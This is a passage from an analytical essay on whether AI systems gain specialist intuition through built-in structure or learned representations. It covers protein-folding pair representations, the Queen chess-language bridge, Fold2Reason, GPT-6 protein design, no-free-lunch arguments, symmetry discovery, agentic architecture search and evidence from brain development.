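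They tested it in a shortened training run of RosettaFold-3, another open model. The scores are LDDT.

| Operations in each block | Single proteins | Protein–protein interfaces | Protein–ligand interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle multiplication and attention | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
| Triangle multiplication and TriHyena | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| TriHyena only | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

Replacing triangle attention did no harm, which agrees with the Boltz-1 result. Replacing both operations did little harm to predictions for single proteins but made predictions for interfaces clearly worse. A plausible reason is that TriHyena never uses the cell for j and k, so the model with both replaced has no operation that multiplies the two other sides of a triangle together. It relies instead on distance along the sequence, which means little when j and k belong to different molecules. Moradzadeh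 and colleagues caution that the model was trained on pieces of 256 tokens but tested on up to 1,100, which could also explain the loss. In Genie2, a program that generates single protein chains, TriHyena replaced every triangle multiplication without measurable harm.

### A learned substitute for the alignment

The strongest recent case for learned representations concerns the sequence alignment. The research organisation Biohub (2026) released the folding model ESMFold2 and a new language model, ESMC, in May. Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, is subtitled "The Bitter Lesson is Coming for Proteins".

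According to Yoo's slides, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, ESMC trained on 2.8 billion sequences, about 56 times as many as ESM2. Its developers fitted a simple classifier to its attention weights using only 20 proteins, then tested whether the classifier could predict which residues far apart in the sequence touch in 20,775 other proteins. The classifier's precision rose steadily with the language model's size and training compute. ESMC had apparently learned from sequences alone much of what biologists use alignments to find. Yoo compares alignments to SIFT, a hand-written image descriptor that Sutton lists among the discarded methods that illustrate the bitter lesson.

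Biohub's model card, *ESMFold2*, reports that the folding model matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on protein complexes, including antibodies bound to their targets. An alignment is optional but still improves accuracy on difficult cases. ESMFold2 still depends partly on hand design, because its training data include AlphaFold's predictions and its architecture, as Yoo describes it, has a vector for every pair of residues. Moradzadeh and colleagues list it among the methods that remove triangle mixing. If that is right, one of the best public models has dropped triangle mixing but kept the pair vectors.

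### Scarce data, habit or working memory?

Data augmentation explains much of why protein-structure models dropped built-in symmetry but kept the pair representation. Rotating a protein gives another correct training example with almost no effort, so a network can learn the symmetry from data. No comparable augmentation teaches it how three distances constrain one another. The network has to learn that from the structures themselves, or its designers have to make it easy to learn.

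Jumper and colleagues argue that their built-in geometry helped the network learn efficiently from a limited number of known structures. If that were the whole explanation, the pair representation should become less useful as data grow. SimpleFold's results fit this prediction but can't confirm it, because its extra data came from models with pair representations. The RNA result is weak evidence against the explanation. Known RNA structures are scarce, yet the plain transformer did slightly better on them, though the test included only 27 structures.

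Engineering habit is a better explanation for keeping triangle attention than for keeping the pair representation. Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that a network could do well without triangle attention, yet most successors kept it for years. Keeping it was reasonable at first, because combining it with triangle multiplication had worked better than using either alone, but Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit in a newer design. In the pair representation, AlphaFold 2 and 3 store 128 numbers for each pair, while the 2026 models Protenix-v2 and RFD4-Proteina store 256 and 384. A team might keep a computationally demanding part out of habit, but would be unlikely to double or triple its size for that reason.

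The table may also help as a large working memory. For a protein of 300 residues, AlphaFold 3 stores about 11.5 million numbers in the pair representation and only 115,000 in the representation of single residues. The TriHyena experiment partly separates the effect of this memory from that of geometric reasoning, because the version without triangle multiplication kept the whole table. That version lost very little accuracy on single proteins and much more at interfaces. Much of the table's benefit for single chains may therefore come from storing relations, while triangle multiplication matters more where separate molecules meet. If ESMFold2 really does without triangle operations, its success with complexes is evidence against even that limited role for them.

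The table's design also relies on much less knowledge about proteins than the parts AlphaFold 3 dropped. Rigid residues and bond angles describe amino acids, but a table of pairs could be used for any set of things whose relations matter. Moradzadeh and colleagues trace triangle attention partly to the edge transformer, a 2021 design that came from research on how networks generalise systematically, not on folding. AlphaFold's designers had to know that relations between residues were worth storing, but the model learned the relations themselves during training.

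## Can a specialist's intuition be attached to a general model?

AlphaFold can predict how two proteins fit together, but it can't use that prediction to plan an experiment or choose between two theories of a disease. The argument for qualitatively superior minds depends on a general reasoner that can draw on such judgements while it thinks about something else. Language models are the obvious candidates, and engineers have connected them to specialist knowledge in three ways.

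A language model can call a specialist as a tool, sending it a question and getting back text or numbers. Engineers can also build a bridge, a set of extra layers that feeds the specialist's internal vectors into the language model. Or they can train the language model itself on the specialist's domain, so that it needs no second network to answer.

A tool passes on far less information than a bridge. After each layer, a recent Leela chess network holds 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares, about 65,000 in all. As a tool, the same network would return only a probability for each of about 30 legal moves and a predicted result, which is enough to choose a move but not to explain it. In Yudkowsky's theory, a sensory modality matters largely because it supplies raw material for new concepts. A tool doesn't supply that material because it returns only its conclusions.

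### Calling specialists as tools

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* that its Claude models had designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen molecule, for example to block it. The company that tested the designs found that 354 of 1,320 bound, or 27%, as quoted by the computational biologist Claus Wilke in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (2026).

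Claude got these results by running open-source specialist models. Horsman's *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (2026) lists several, including RFdiffusion3, which generates protein shapes, and ProteinMPNN, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a given shape. Horsman argues that the advance lay in coordinating these models through natural language, not in any new grasp of protein physics. The coordination itself relied on a human-written prompt of about 30,000 tokens that covered which tools to use, how to filter designs and which scores to trust. In a second post, *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026), Wilke credits the high success rate mainly to that prompt's instruction to score the designs with Biohub's folding model ESMFold2.

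Much of the intuition about which designs would bind therefore came from ESMFold2. Its quick scores let Claude discard bad options early, as single-pass intuition would. But Claude receives only scores and predicted structures, so it can't form new concepts from the vectors ESMFold2 uses to produce them. A human designer with the same tools has the same limit. The search around the scores isn't cheap either. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computation for each target.

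### Connecting a language model to Leela

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a bridge. Their system, Queen, joins a Leela network with 240 million parameters to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion. Extra attention layers sit between the language model's own layers. In these, the text supplies the queries and Leela supplies the keys and values, so each word can draw on any of the 64 squares. If h is the language model's vector for a word and e stands for Leela's vectors, an extra layer computes

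h′ = h + tanh(a) · Attention(h, e)

where a is a learned number that starts at zero, so the bridge has no effect at first and opens gradually during training. Queen has 16 of these layers, with about 470 million parameters in total, nearly twice as many as Leela itself. They connect successive stages of Leela's processing to successive depths of the language model, which can therefore use Leela's early features as well as its final ones.

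The researchers first trained the bridge to read Leela's vectors while leaving both networks unchanged. A program generated questions about chess positions and computed the answers. The first questions were about where the pieces stood, and the next were about legal moves, captures and checks. Later questions covered the same topics for the position after up to eight further moves. On new positions, the system answered at least 96% of each type correctly.

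Next, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol explained 15,000 positions, and about 8,600 of its explanations passed a check for illegal and bad moves. After training on these, the system wrote fluently but often recommended poor moves. It then underwent seven rounds of training modelled on AlphaZero's loop between intuition and search. In each round, it proposed three moves for a position and analysed the resulting positions. Another language model merged these analyses into one explanation of the original position, and the system trained on that explanation. It thus learned to write directly what had previously required a small search. Throughout, Stockfish supplied a good move when all three proposals were bad, and the researchers used its evaluations to reject explanations that were no improvement.

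| System | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster (Lichess blitz) | 2,730 |
| Queen | 2,697 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2,071 |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1,782 |

Each model played only 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines, so Queen's rating has a margin of error of well over 100 points either way. Its lead over the general models is still too large to be chance. Queen writes out an analysis before picking a move, so its rating doesn't measure intuition in the strict sense. Even with that analysis, Queen is about 290 points weaker than the Leela network inside it, which picks its move in one pass. The analysis therefore doesn't make up for what is lost between Leela and the rest of Queen.

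Bhaskar and colleagues also tested versions with parts removed. They did this before the seven rounds, so the baseline is the rating of 1,782. In one test they removed Leela and the bridge and gave the language model a written list of the pieces and their squares. In another they kept Leela but skipped the questions that train the bridge to read it. Both versions were rated 514. A different model that lost all 32 of its games got the same rating, so 514 is probably the bottom of the scale and a poor measure of how weak these versions were.

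The results on 1,000 tactical puzzles are more informative. The complete system avoided a mistake on the first move in 73.9% of puzzles. Without Leela the figure was 9.7%, and with Leela but without the questions it was 1.3%. The language model clearly couldn't learn good chess from a few thousand explanations. Leela's vectors were equally useless to it until it had extensive training in reading them, which supports Waszek's point that the usefulness of a representation depends on the system that uses it.

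### Does Queen understand the positions?

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Queen simply copies Leela's preferred move and makes up a reason for it. They used 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost equally good. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, and in 14.7% its move was not among Leela's top five. They conclude that Queen doesn't just reproduce Leela's choices.

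This is weak evidence of independent judgement. When five moves are nearly equal, a slightly inaccurate copy of Leela would often pick a different one too. The evidence would be stronger if Queen found the right move in positions where Leela goes wrong, but the paper doesn't report such a test. The gain of 915 points over the seven rounds doesn't show that the language model learned chess for itself either. Leela's vectors already supported stronger play than any version of Queen achieved, so the extra training may mostly have improved the language model's ability to use them.

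The system's answers to questions about future positions are better evidence of some understanding. Leela's vectors describe the current board, so the system has to work out what changes after a given series of moves. It can do this reliably, so it has access to much more than a recommended move.

Queen's grasp of chess ideas is much poorer. GPT-5.6-Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5. Queen scored 3.51 for its choice of moves and variations to discuss, the same as Sol itself. It scored 2.76 for the correct use of concepts such as forks and pins, against 3.30 for Gemini and 3.61 for Sol. Sol was partly grading its own work, but the published sample also shows the weakness. Queen writes that a black knight on f8 is "still on its starting square", although knights start on b8 and g8. General models that play far worse describe chess more accurately. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that mistaken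 ideas remain each time analyses are merged and then become training data.

Queen mostly puts another network's judgement into words, and the words are less reliable than the judgement. That falls short of a sensory modality in Yudkowsky's sense. The published tests also cover only chess, so they don't show whether the language model could use what it gets from Leela in an argument about anything else.

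Hand-made features were useful for teaching Queen to talk. One variant replaced Sol's explanations with template sentences based on Stockfish's old evaluation features. It started at 2,115 instead of 1,782 and was still ahead after three more rounds, at 2,497 against 2,346. But the templates described lines that Stockfish had checked, so the head start may be due more to better moves than to better vocabulary.

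Other teams have built similar connections. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* feeds vectors from the protein model ESM3 into a language model, which then writes out its reasoning about what a protein does. The language model can draw on ESM3's training on millions of sequences instead of learning protein biology from scratch. *UniMaia* (2026) works in the other direction, using language to steer a frozen Leela network towards more human-like play.

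### Training a language model on protein structures

A bridge keeps the specialist's knowledge in a separate network. The alternative is to put it into the general model's own weights. *AMix-2* (2026) does this by giving text and protein sequences a shared set of tokens, so one model can discuss proteins and design them. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* whether such training also helps with problems unrelated to proteins.

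Their method, Fold2Reason, starts from Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They took 1,000 proteins with known structures and used a program to generate 12 questions about each, such as whether residues 23 and 147 touch. They gave the model the amino-acid sequence, in many cases with related sequences, but never the coordinates. They also added two modules during training. A small "workspace" passed information between residues, and a geometry decoder predicted the protein's shape from the model's internal vectors. The researchers removed both modules before testing, so any improvement had to be in the language model itself.

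The model's average accuracy on ten general benchmarks rose from 45.09% to 48.33%. Accuracy improved on all ten, most on hard questions about graphs (6.8 points) and visual puzzles about space (6.1 points). Liu and colleagues compared this result with three controls trained for the same number of steps in the same 12-question format. The controls didn't use the extra modules, so the fairest comparison is with a version of the protein training that also left them out.

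| Training | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct protein answers, workspace and geometry decoder | +3.23 |
| Correct protein answers, workspace only | +2.93 |
| Correct protein answers, no extra modules | +3.22 |
| Answers from a random arrangement of points | +0.92 |
| Copying answers given in the prompt | −0.09 |
| Answers taken from other proteins | −0.27 |

The modules contributed almost nothing to the average score. Adding the geometry decoder to the workspace gained 0.30 points, and it slightly lowered the score in one of the three training runs. Leaving out both modules worked just as well as including both. The benefit came from ordinary questions and answers, which is a point in favour of learned representations, although people had to choose the questions.

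The controls rule out the simplest explanation, that the model only got used to answering multiple-choice questions, but they don't show that the effect depends on proteins. In the control with random points, the answers were consistent with one another, but the model couldn't work them out from the protein it saw. The copying control didn't require it to solve anything. None of the three controls used a hard problem with correct answers from another domain, so any sufficiently hard puzzle with checkable answers might have the same effect.

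The model also never became good at protein folding. Its predicted structures had an average TM-score of 0.17, about the same as for two unrelated proteins. When the researchers doubled the number of training proteins from 2,000 to 4,000, accuracy on new protein questions fell from 54.6% to 41.8%, but scores on general benchmarks were still 3.02 points above the starting level. The improvement therefore can't depend much on intuition for proteins. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the model learned reusable reasoning, became better at using abilities it already had, or adapted to the format of the answers.

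The effect also varied between model families. Training on the questions alone raised the average by 5.41 points for a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters and by 1.53 for InternVL3.5-8B, but by only 0.07 for Google's Gemma-4-12B. Fold2Reason shows that specialist data can improve a general model, but it is not an example of a general model acquiring a specialist's intuition.

### Designing proteins with reasoning and code

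Alternatively, a general model might not need the specialist's intuition. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its GPT-6 models can design protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how one model approached IL-7Rα, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how a binder and the receptor might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

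In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets, and specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest, according to the Japanese news site oaoage (*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026). The original paper on the specialist RFdiffusion reported 19%, and Claude with newer specialist tools reached 27%. The targets and tests differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

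GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a protein that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their target. This is easier than designing a binder from scratch, because the overall shape is known to be suitable.

On a computer benchmark for designing a protein around a given fragment, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialist model from 2023. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Newer specialists, such as *RFD4-Proteina* from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA, would be a harder test. GPT-6.2 also placed small molecules correctly in proteins about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialist DiffDock-L, though OpenAI warns that its models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

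These results are impressive for general reasoning but are little evidence of single-pass intuition. The model drew on geometry and chemistry that people have written about at length, and it used code to try out many possibilities. A person without any feel for proteins could in principle work the same way, only much more slowly. According to oaoage, the GPT-6 models are weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence. Specialist networks are clearly better than human intuition at this task, and written reasoning helps little with it because nobody knows a short series of steps from sequence to fold. OpenAI also used specialist models to judge quickly which candidates looked promising. 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026) names two of them, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2. ESMFold2 also scored Claude's designs.

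The reasoning still depends on intuition, however. GPT-6 has to propose a plausible interaction before it has any code to run, and a model with poor judgement would waste its effort on hopeless ones. Researchers could measure that judgement by asking for designs without written reasoning or code and comparing the success rate with that of designs made using them. Reasoning could also become a source of intuition, as search did for AlphaZero and Queen, if OpenAI trained later models to reach the same designs directly. Checking the results would be slower than in chess because the designs have to be tested in a laboratory.

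## Who could design modules for domains that no human understands?

A chemist who asks a model for a protein binder knows what the protein should do and can test it in a laboratory. The argument for qualitatively superior minds also covers domains that people understand far less. People would gain more from a machine with better intuition than theirs in those domains, but they could contribute less to its design, because designers can build in only what they know.

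### Knowing a symmetry without knowing the answers

People can design modules for a domain without understanding it completely. In physics, they can know a lot about the form of an answer without knowing the answer. Rotational symmetry holds even for molecules that no chemist has made, and so does the mathematics behind the detailed geometry in eSEN, the force-field network that improved fastest with scale.

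Code has symmetries too, but the ones people can list leave out most of what matters. Exchanging the names of a program's ten variables in any of the 3,628,800 possible ways doesn't change what the program does, and swapping two unrelated lines usually doesn't either. A designer could build both facts into a network, but renaming and reordering can't turn Yudkowsky's recursive Fibonacci program into the equivalent one with a loop. Designers could add more rules, as compiler writers do, but no list can cover every pair of equivalent programs.

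Modules are harder to design for social systems. An economist might build in the rule that doubling every price, wage and debt changes nothing, since everyone can still afford the same things. But people often react to the number on a payslip as well as to what the money buys. The rule is only approximately true, so a model with enough data would do better without it.

Vaguer knowledge applies to more domains. AlphaFold's assumption that relations between parts matter is probably also true of programs and markets. But because the assumption is so vague, a system built on it must still learn nearly everything in training.

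### Can one learner suit every domain?

Training has a matching difficulty, because a learner's bias may be wrong for a domain if nobody chose it to suit that domain. Suppose a learner must answer yes or no in eight possible cases and has seen the answers to six. The other two answers can combine in four ways, all of which fit the data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last, which averages 50%. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, which people often cite to argue that each domain needs its own specially designed learner.

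Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that Wolpert's average counts every possible problem equally, and nearly all possible problems are noise. They measure how random data is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The chance that a random string of bits has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in half a million. Real datasets compress by far more than 20 bits. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on many real problems, though it does badly on noise, as any learner would.

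Neural networks seem to have this preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the main assumption behind convolution was false, yet the networks still performed well on new cases. Even untrained language models with random weights produced repetitive sequences much more often than chance would. Repetition is a very basic kind of simplicity, though, so the results from the tables are better evidence.

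There is also a mathematical reason to trust simple rules. Suppose a rule takes K bits to write down and n training examples test it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a rule can be written in 1,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new cases will be at most about 6 percentage points higher than in training. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the limit is about 19 points. These limits hold in any domain, familiar or not, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the training examples. They don't guarantee that a short rule fits the data, or that training will find it.

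Finding the simple laws behind a domain could be the harder part. A short program can generate the output of a good cipher with a short key, but that output looks like noise to anyone without the key. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers can't carry out many simple algorithms in a single pass, because the computation in each pass is limited. A domain could therefore follow simple laws and still be opaque to a network that gets only one pass.

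People kept today's architectures because they worked on images, speech and text. The tables are unlike any of these, but people chose which columns to record, presumably expecting them to be relevant. Transformers also learn some symmetries poorly, such as stretches and shears. I find the reply convincing against the claim that every domain needs its own design, and it probably holds for unfamiliar molecules, which obey the same physics as familiar ones. The reply is much weaker for a domain whose regularities nobody can describe.

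Goldblum and colleagues use the same mathematics to calculate that if someone chose among 100 million models using only 20,000 test examples, the chosen model's measured error would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. A machine might therefore get around the problem by trying many designs that no person has any reason to prefer and keeping whichever works.

### Machines that look for symmetries

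In *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, Efe and Ozakin (2026) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits after shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. The network had no information about which pixels had been neighbours. It had to learn an operation that behaves like sliding the picture one step sideways, along with a filter that reveals the picture.

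Two main clues guided the network. The statistics of the output should stay the same after a slide, and different points of the output should share as little information as possible, which favours a sharp picture over a blurred one. A further term stopped the network from producing a trivial output. For 15 by 15 pixel crops, the recovered images had a correlation of 0.995 with the originals, compared with 0.790 for the best alternative method. For 27 by 27 pixel crops, the figures were 0.947 and 0.702.

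The other test is closer to a domain that people don't understand. It used about 1,100 recordings from 110 neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at striped patterns in six orientations. Without being given the orientations, the network arranged the recordings around a circle, and their positions correlated with the true orientations at 0.851, compared with 0.551 for the best alternative.

But Efe and Ozakin had to assume that the data came from some hidden space in which nearby points are related and the statistics are the same everywhere. They cropped the digits at random positions to make the second assumption true. They warn that the method may distort the signal to fit this assumption when it is only partly true. Their hidden spaces are also limited to rectangles and shapes that wrap around, such as circles. It's far from obvious that a legal system or a large program has a hidden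 space of this kind.

Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* that an algorithm can recover an unknown symmetry from data in a reasonable time, but people still have to supply a finite group of candidate transformations. The true symmetry also has to make up a large enough share of that group, because the algorithm draws candidates at random until it finds some that belong to the true symmetry.

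A function of 20 items has 2.4 × 10^18 possible reorderings, which the algorithm samples at random. If the order of the first 19 items doesn't matter, one reordering in 20 leaves the output the same, and the algorithm soon finds the symmetry. If swapping two particular items is the only change that leaves the output the same, random draws will practically never hit that swap. A person who already suspected those two items could test the swap at once.

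Other methods reduce what people have to specify. LieNLSD, from *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025), determines how many symmetries a changing physical system has and writes them as formulas, including nonlinear ones that many earlier methods could not represent. *LieDiscover* (2026) adapts its library of symbolic terms during the search to address the remaining dependence on families of transformations that someone chose in advance. These methods are progress for physics, where useful symmetries often have short formulas. We have less reason to expect a short formula for the relation between two programs that do the same thing.

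### Machines that design networks

AI agents can also search for whole network designs without looking for a symmetry first. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose and test up to 160 networks for each of 17 tasks. Claude then turned the best one into a template with interchangeable parts, and a conventional search program tried up to 160 combinations of them. The resulting networks beat all published rivals, including networks that experts had designed for the purpose, on 11 of the 17 tasks.

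Seven of the tasks came from a competition that hid what the data were about. Claude was given the shape of the data and a placeholder name, though it could run code to examine the data. It identified the real subject of only one task, which was predicting the results of chess games. Claude's average error was 13.06%, compared with 15.04% for the best conventional search method on each task. The table gives the error rates for each task, with the competition's own classification of the task in the second column.

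| Task | Could an expert design a network for it? | Best earlier method | Claude plus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddNIST | yes | 2.09% | 2.42% |
| MultNIST | yes | 1.90% | 3.53% |
| CIFARTile | yes | 7.72% | 8.48% |
| Chesseract (chess results) | yes | 31.17% | 31.39% |
| Language | hardly | 2.08% | 0.49% |
| Gutenberg (authorship) | hardly | 45.98% | 44.17% |
| GeoClassing | hardly | 3.97% | 0.97% |

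Claude's networks lost on all four tasks for which an expert could have designed a good network, and won on all three for which that is nearly impossible without special tools. We would hope for this pattern if machines are to design modules where people can't, but it rests on one run per task. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the Language task ten times, the average error was 2.10%, no better than the earlier record. Authorship is also a domain that people understand well enough, even though they don't know what kind of network suits it.

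When Claude did recognise the subject, it drew on human knowledge. In the chess task, it designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece, much as a human designer might. The search then replaced the gates on the individual branches with a single gate where the branches meet.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated more of the research. Their agents proposed, trained and analysed 1,773 variants of DeltaNet, an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation on long texts. The best variant raised the average score on 14 tests from 51.04 to 52.01, while Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 51.38. But the agents had used eight of these tests to choose among their designs. On the other six, the best variant beat DeltaNet by only 0.25 points.

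Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to classify where the agents' ideas came from. About 52% came from human papers, 38% came from the agents' own experiments, and 10% were original. Among the 105 most successful designs, only 6.6% were original. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of AI agents as designers of computer hardware, the agents proposed a new mechanism in only one of 72 submissions, and it made the result worse.

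These figures suggest that the agents mostly recombined what people already knew. Some of that was deliberate, since Xu and colleagues gave their agents summaries of about 100 papers to work from. The agents also ran mainly on o3 and GPT-4.1, which are now old, so newer models may be more original. For domains that no human understands, I think the share of ideas that came from experiments matters more than the share that were original. The share from experiments rose to 45% among the successful designs, and those ideas drew on results that were not in any human paper.

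### Where Yudkowsky and Sutton could agree

A machine that builds its own modules would fit both Yudkowsky's theory and Sutton's advice. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the first sensory modalities, but he thought the system would use whatever intelligence it had, however primitive, to build further complexity. An AI could eventually build the codic cortex that its programmers could not. Sutton writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". If a system discovers a regularity and builds a specialised module around it, Sutton has no reason to object, because no person designed the module.

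Yudkowsky and Sutton would still disagree about what the system should start with. Yudkowsky blames AI's early failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence, and thinks even a primitive mind needs many specialised parts that work together. Sutton would let the system find such parts itself. Existing systems would not fully satisfy either of them. Efe and Ozakin built in assumptions about space and symmetry, which Sutton lists among the things to leave out, and the agents that design networks rely heavily on human papers.

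The no-free-lunch problem also applies here, because a machine that searches for designs needs a bias about which ones to try. Claude's templates could have up to 20 slots with eight alternatives each, or about 10^18 combinations, and the search tried at most 160. The results therefore depended almost entirely on which alternatives Claude put in the slots. For a fluid-flow problem, Claude filled the key slots with variations on one known design, and the search found nothing better.

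### What the brain is evidence for

Both sides also appeal to the brain, which has good intuition in many domains. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems our ancestors faced. Yudkowsky's theory builds on their work, and he quotes their remark that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build in simple and general principles. If they are right, human intuition comes mostly from built-in modules.

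Jacob Cannell rejects this view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), arguing that the brain is mostly a general learning system that acquires its specialised abilities from experience. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that over 90% of the brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts out useless, like a network with random weights, and becomes useful only by learning. But the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and is wired directly to another that makes them run.

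The most striking evidence for general learning comes from an experiment in which neuroscientists rerouted the nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In some blind people, the visual cortex helps them navigate by echoes. Cannell thinks these cases refute the idea that each region of the cortex has complex innate circuits for its own task.

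The rewiring experiments are strong evidence against that idea, but they don't show that the cortex can learn everything. The rewired regions don't work as well as normal ones. The ferrets' retinas were also intact, so evolved machinery had processed the signals before they reached the cortex. Sight and hearing are also both natural senses, and their signals may be similar enough for one kind of circuit to process both.

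Some people are born unable to recognise faces, and other parts of their cortex never fully take over the task. This is hard to explain if any region can learn any task. The same abilities also appear in roughly the same parts of the cortex in different people, and even in different species. Cannell proposes that regions specialise according to which nerve fibres reach them, which could explain the consistent layout but less easily explains lifelong face blindness. But face recognition may be less specialised than it looks. Yudkowsky cites evidence that the same brain tissue helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

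Evidence from newborns is also hard to interpret. If the cortex learns from scratch, anything useful that a newborn does must come from elsewhere in the brain, and some researchers think the brainstem controls newborns' movements. Researchers still dispute the famous finding that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because flashing lights and music also make newborns stick out their tongues. By three months, a baby has also had about four million waking seconds to learn.

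Byrnes thinks the cortex learns from scratch but isn't a blank slate, because it has innate learning rules and an innate large-scale wiring plan. He would still call it learning from scratch if different regions used 50,000 different learning rules. His view therefore allows a great deal of inductive bias, but it rules out ready-made knowledge in the cortex, such as a face detector that works before a baby has seen a face.

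This disagreement bears on Yudkowsky's claim that people lack a modality for code. If Byrnes is right, programmers don't need an innate module to develop one. They may lack it because they start late, see little code, and read it slowly as text on a screen. A network that takes in millions of whole programs might then develop a codic cortex through training alone. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, something would have to supply a specialized module for code, as evolution did for vision.

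Whatever designs a module for code wouldn't have to understand code. Evolution produced the retina without any knowledge of optics, because animals that saw better left more offspring. A module could also combine innate and learned parts. In an invented example from Byrnes, a bird is born able to recognise a good song but not to sing one, and it learns by trial and error to produce songs that its brainstem recognises as good. People could likewise supply only a test of success, which is often possible for code because a computer can run a program and check the result. For a social system, it might take decades to find out whether a judgement was right, and people might still disagree.
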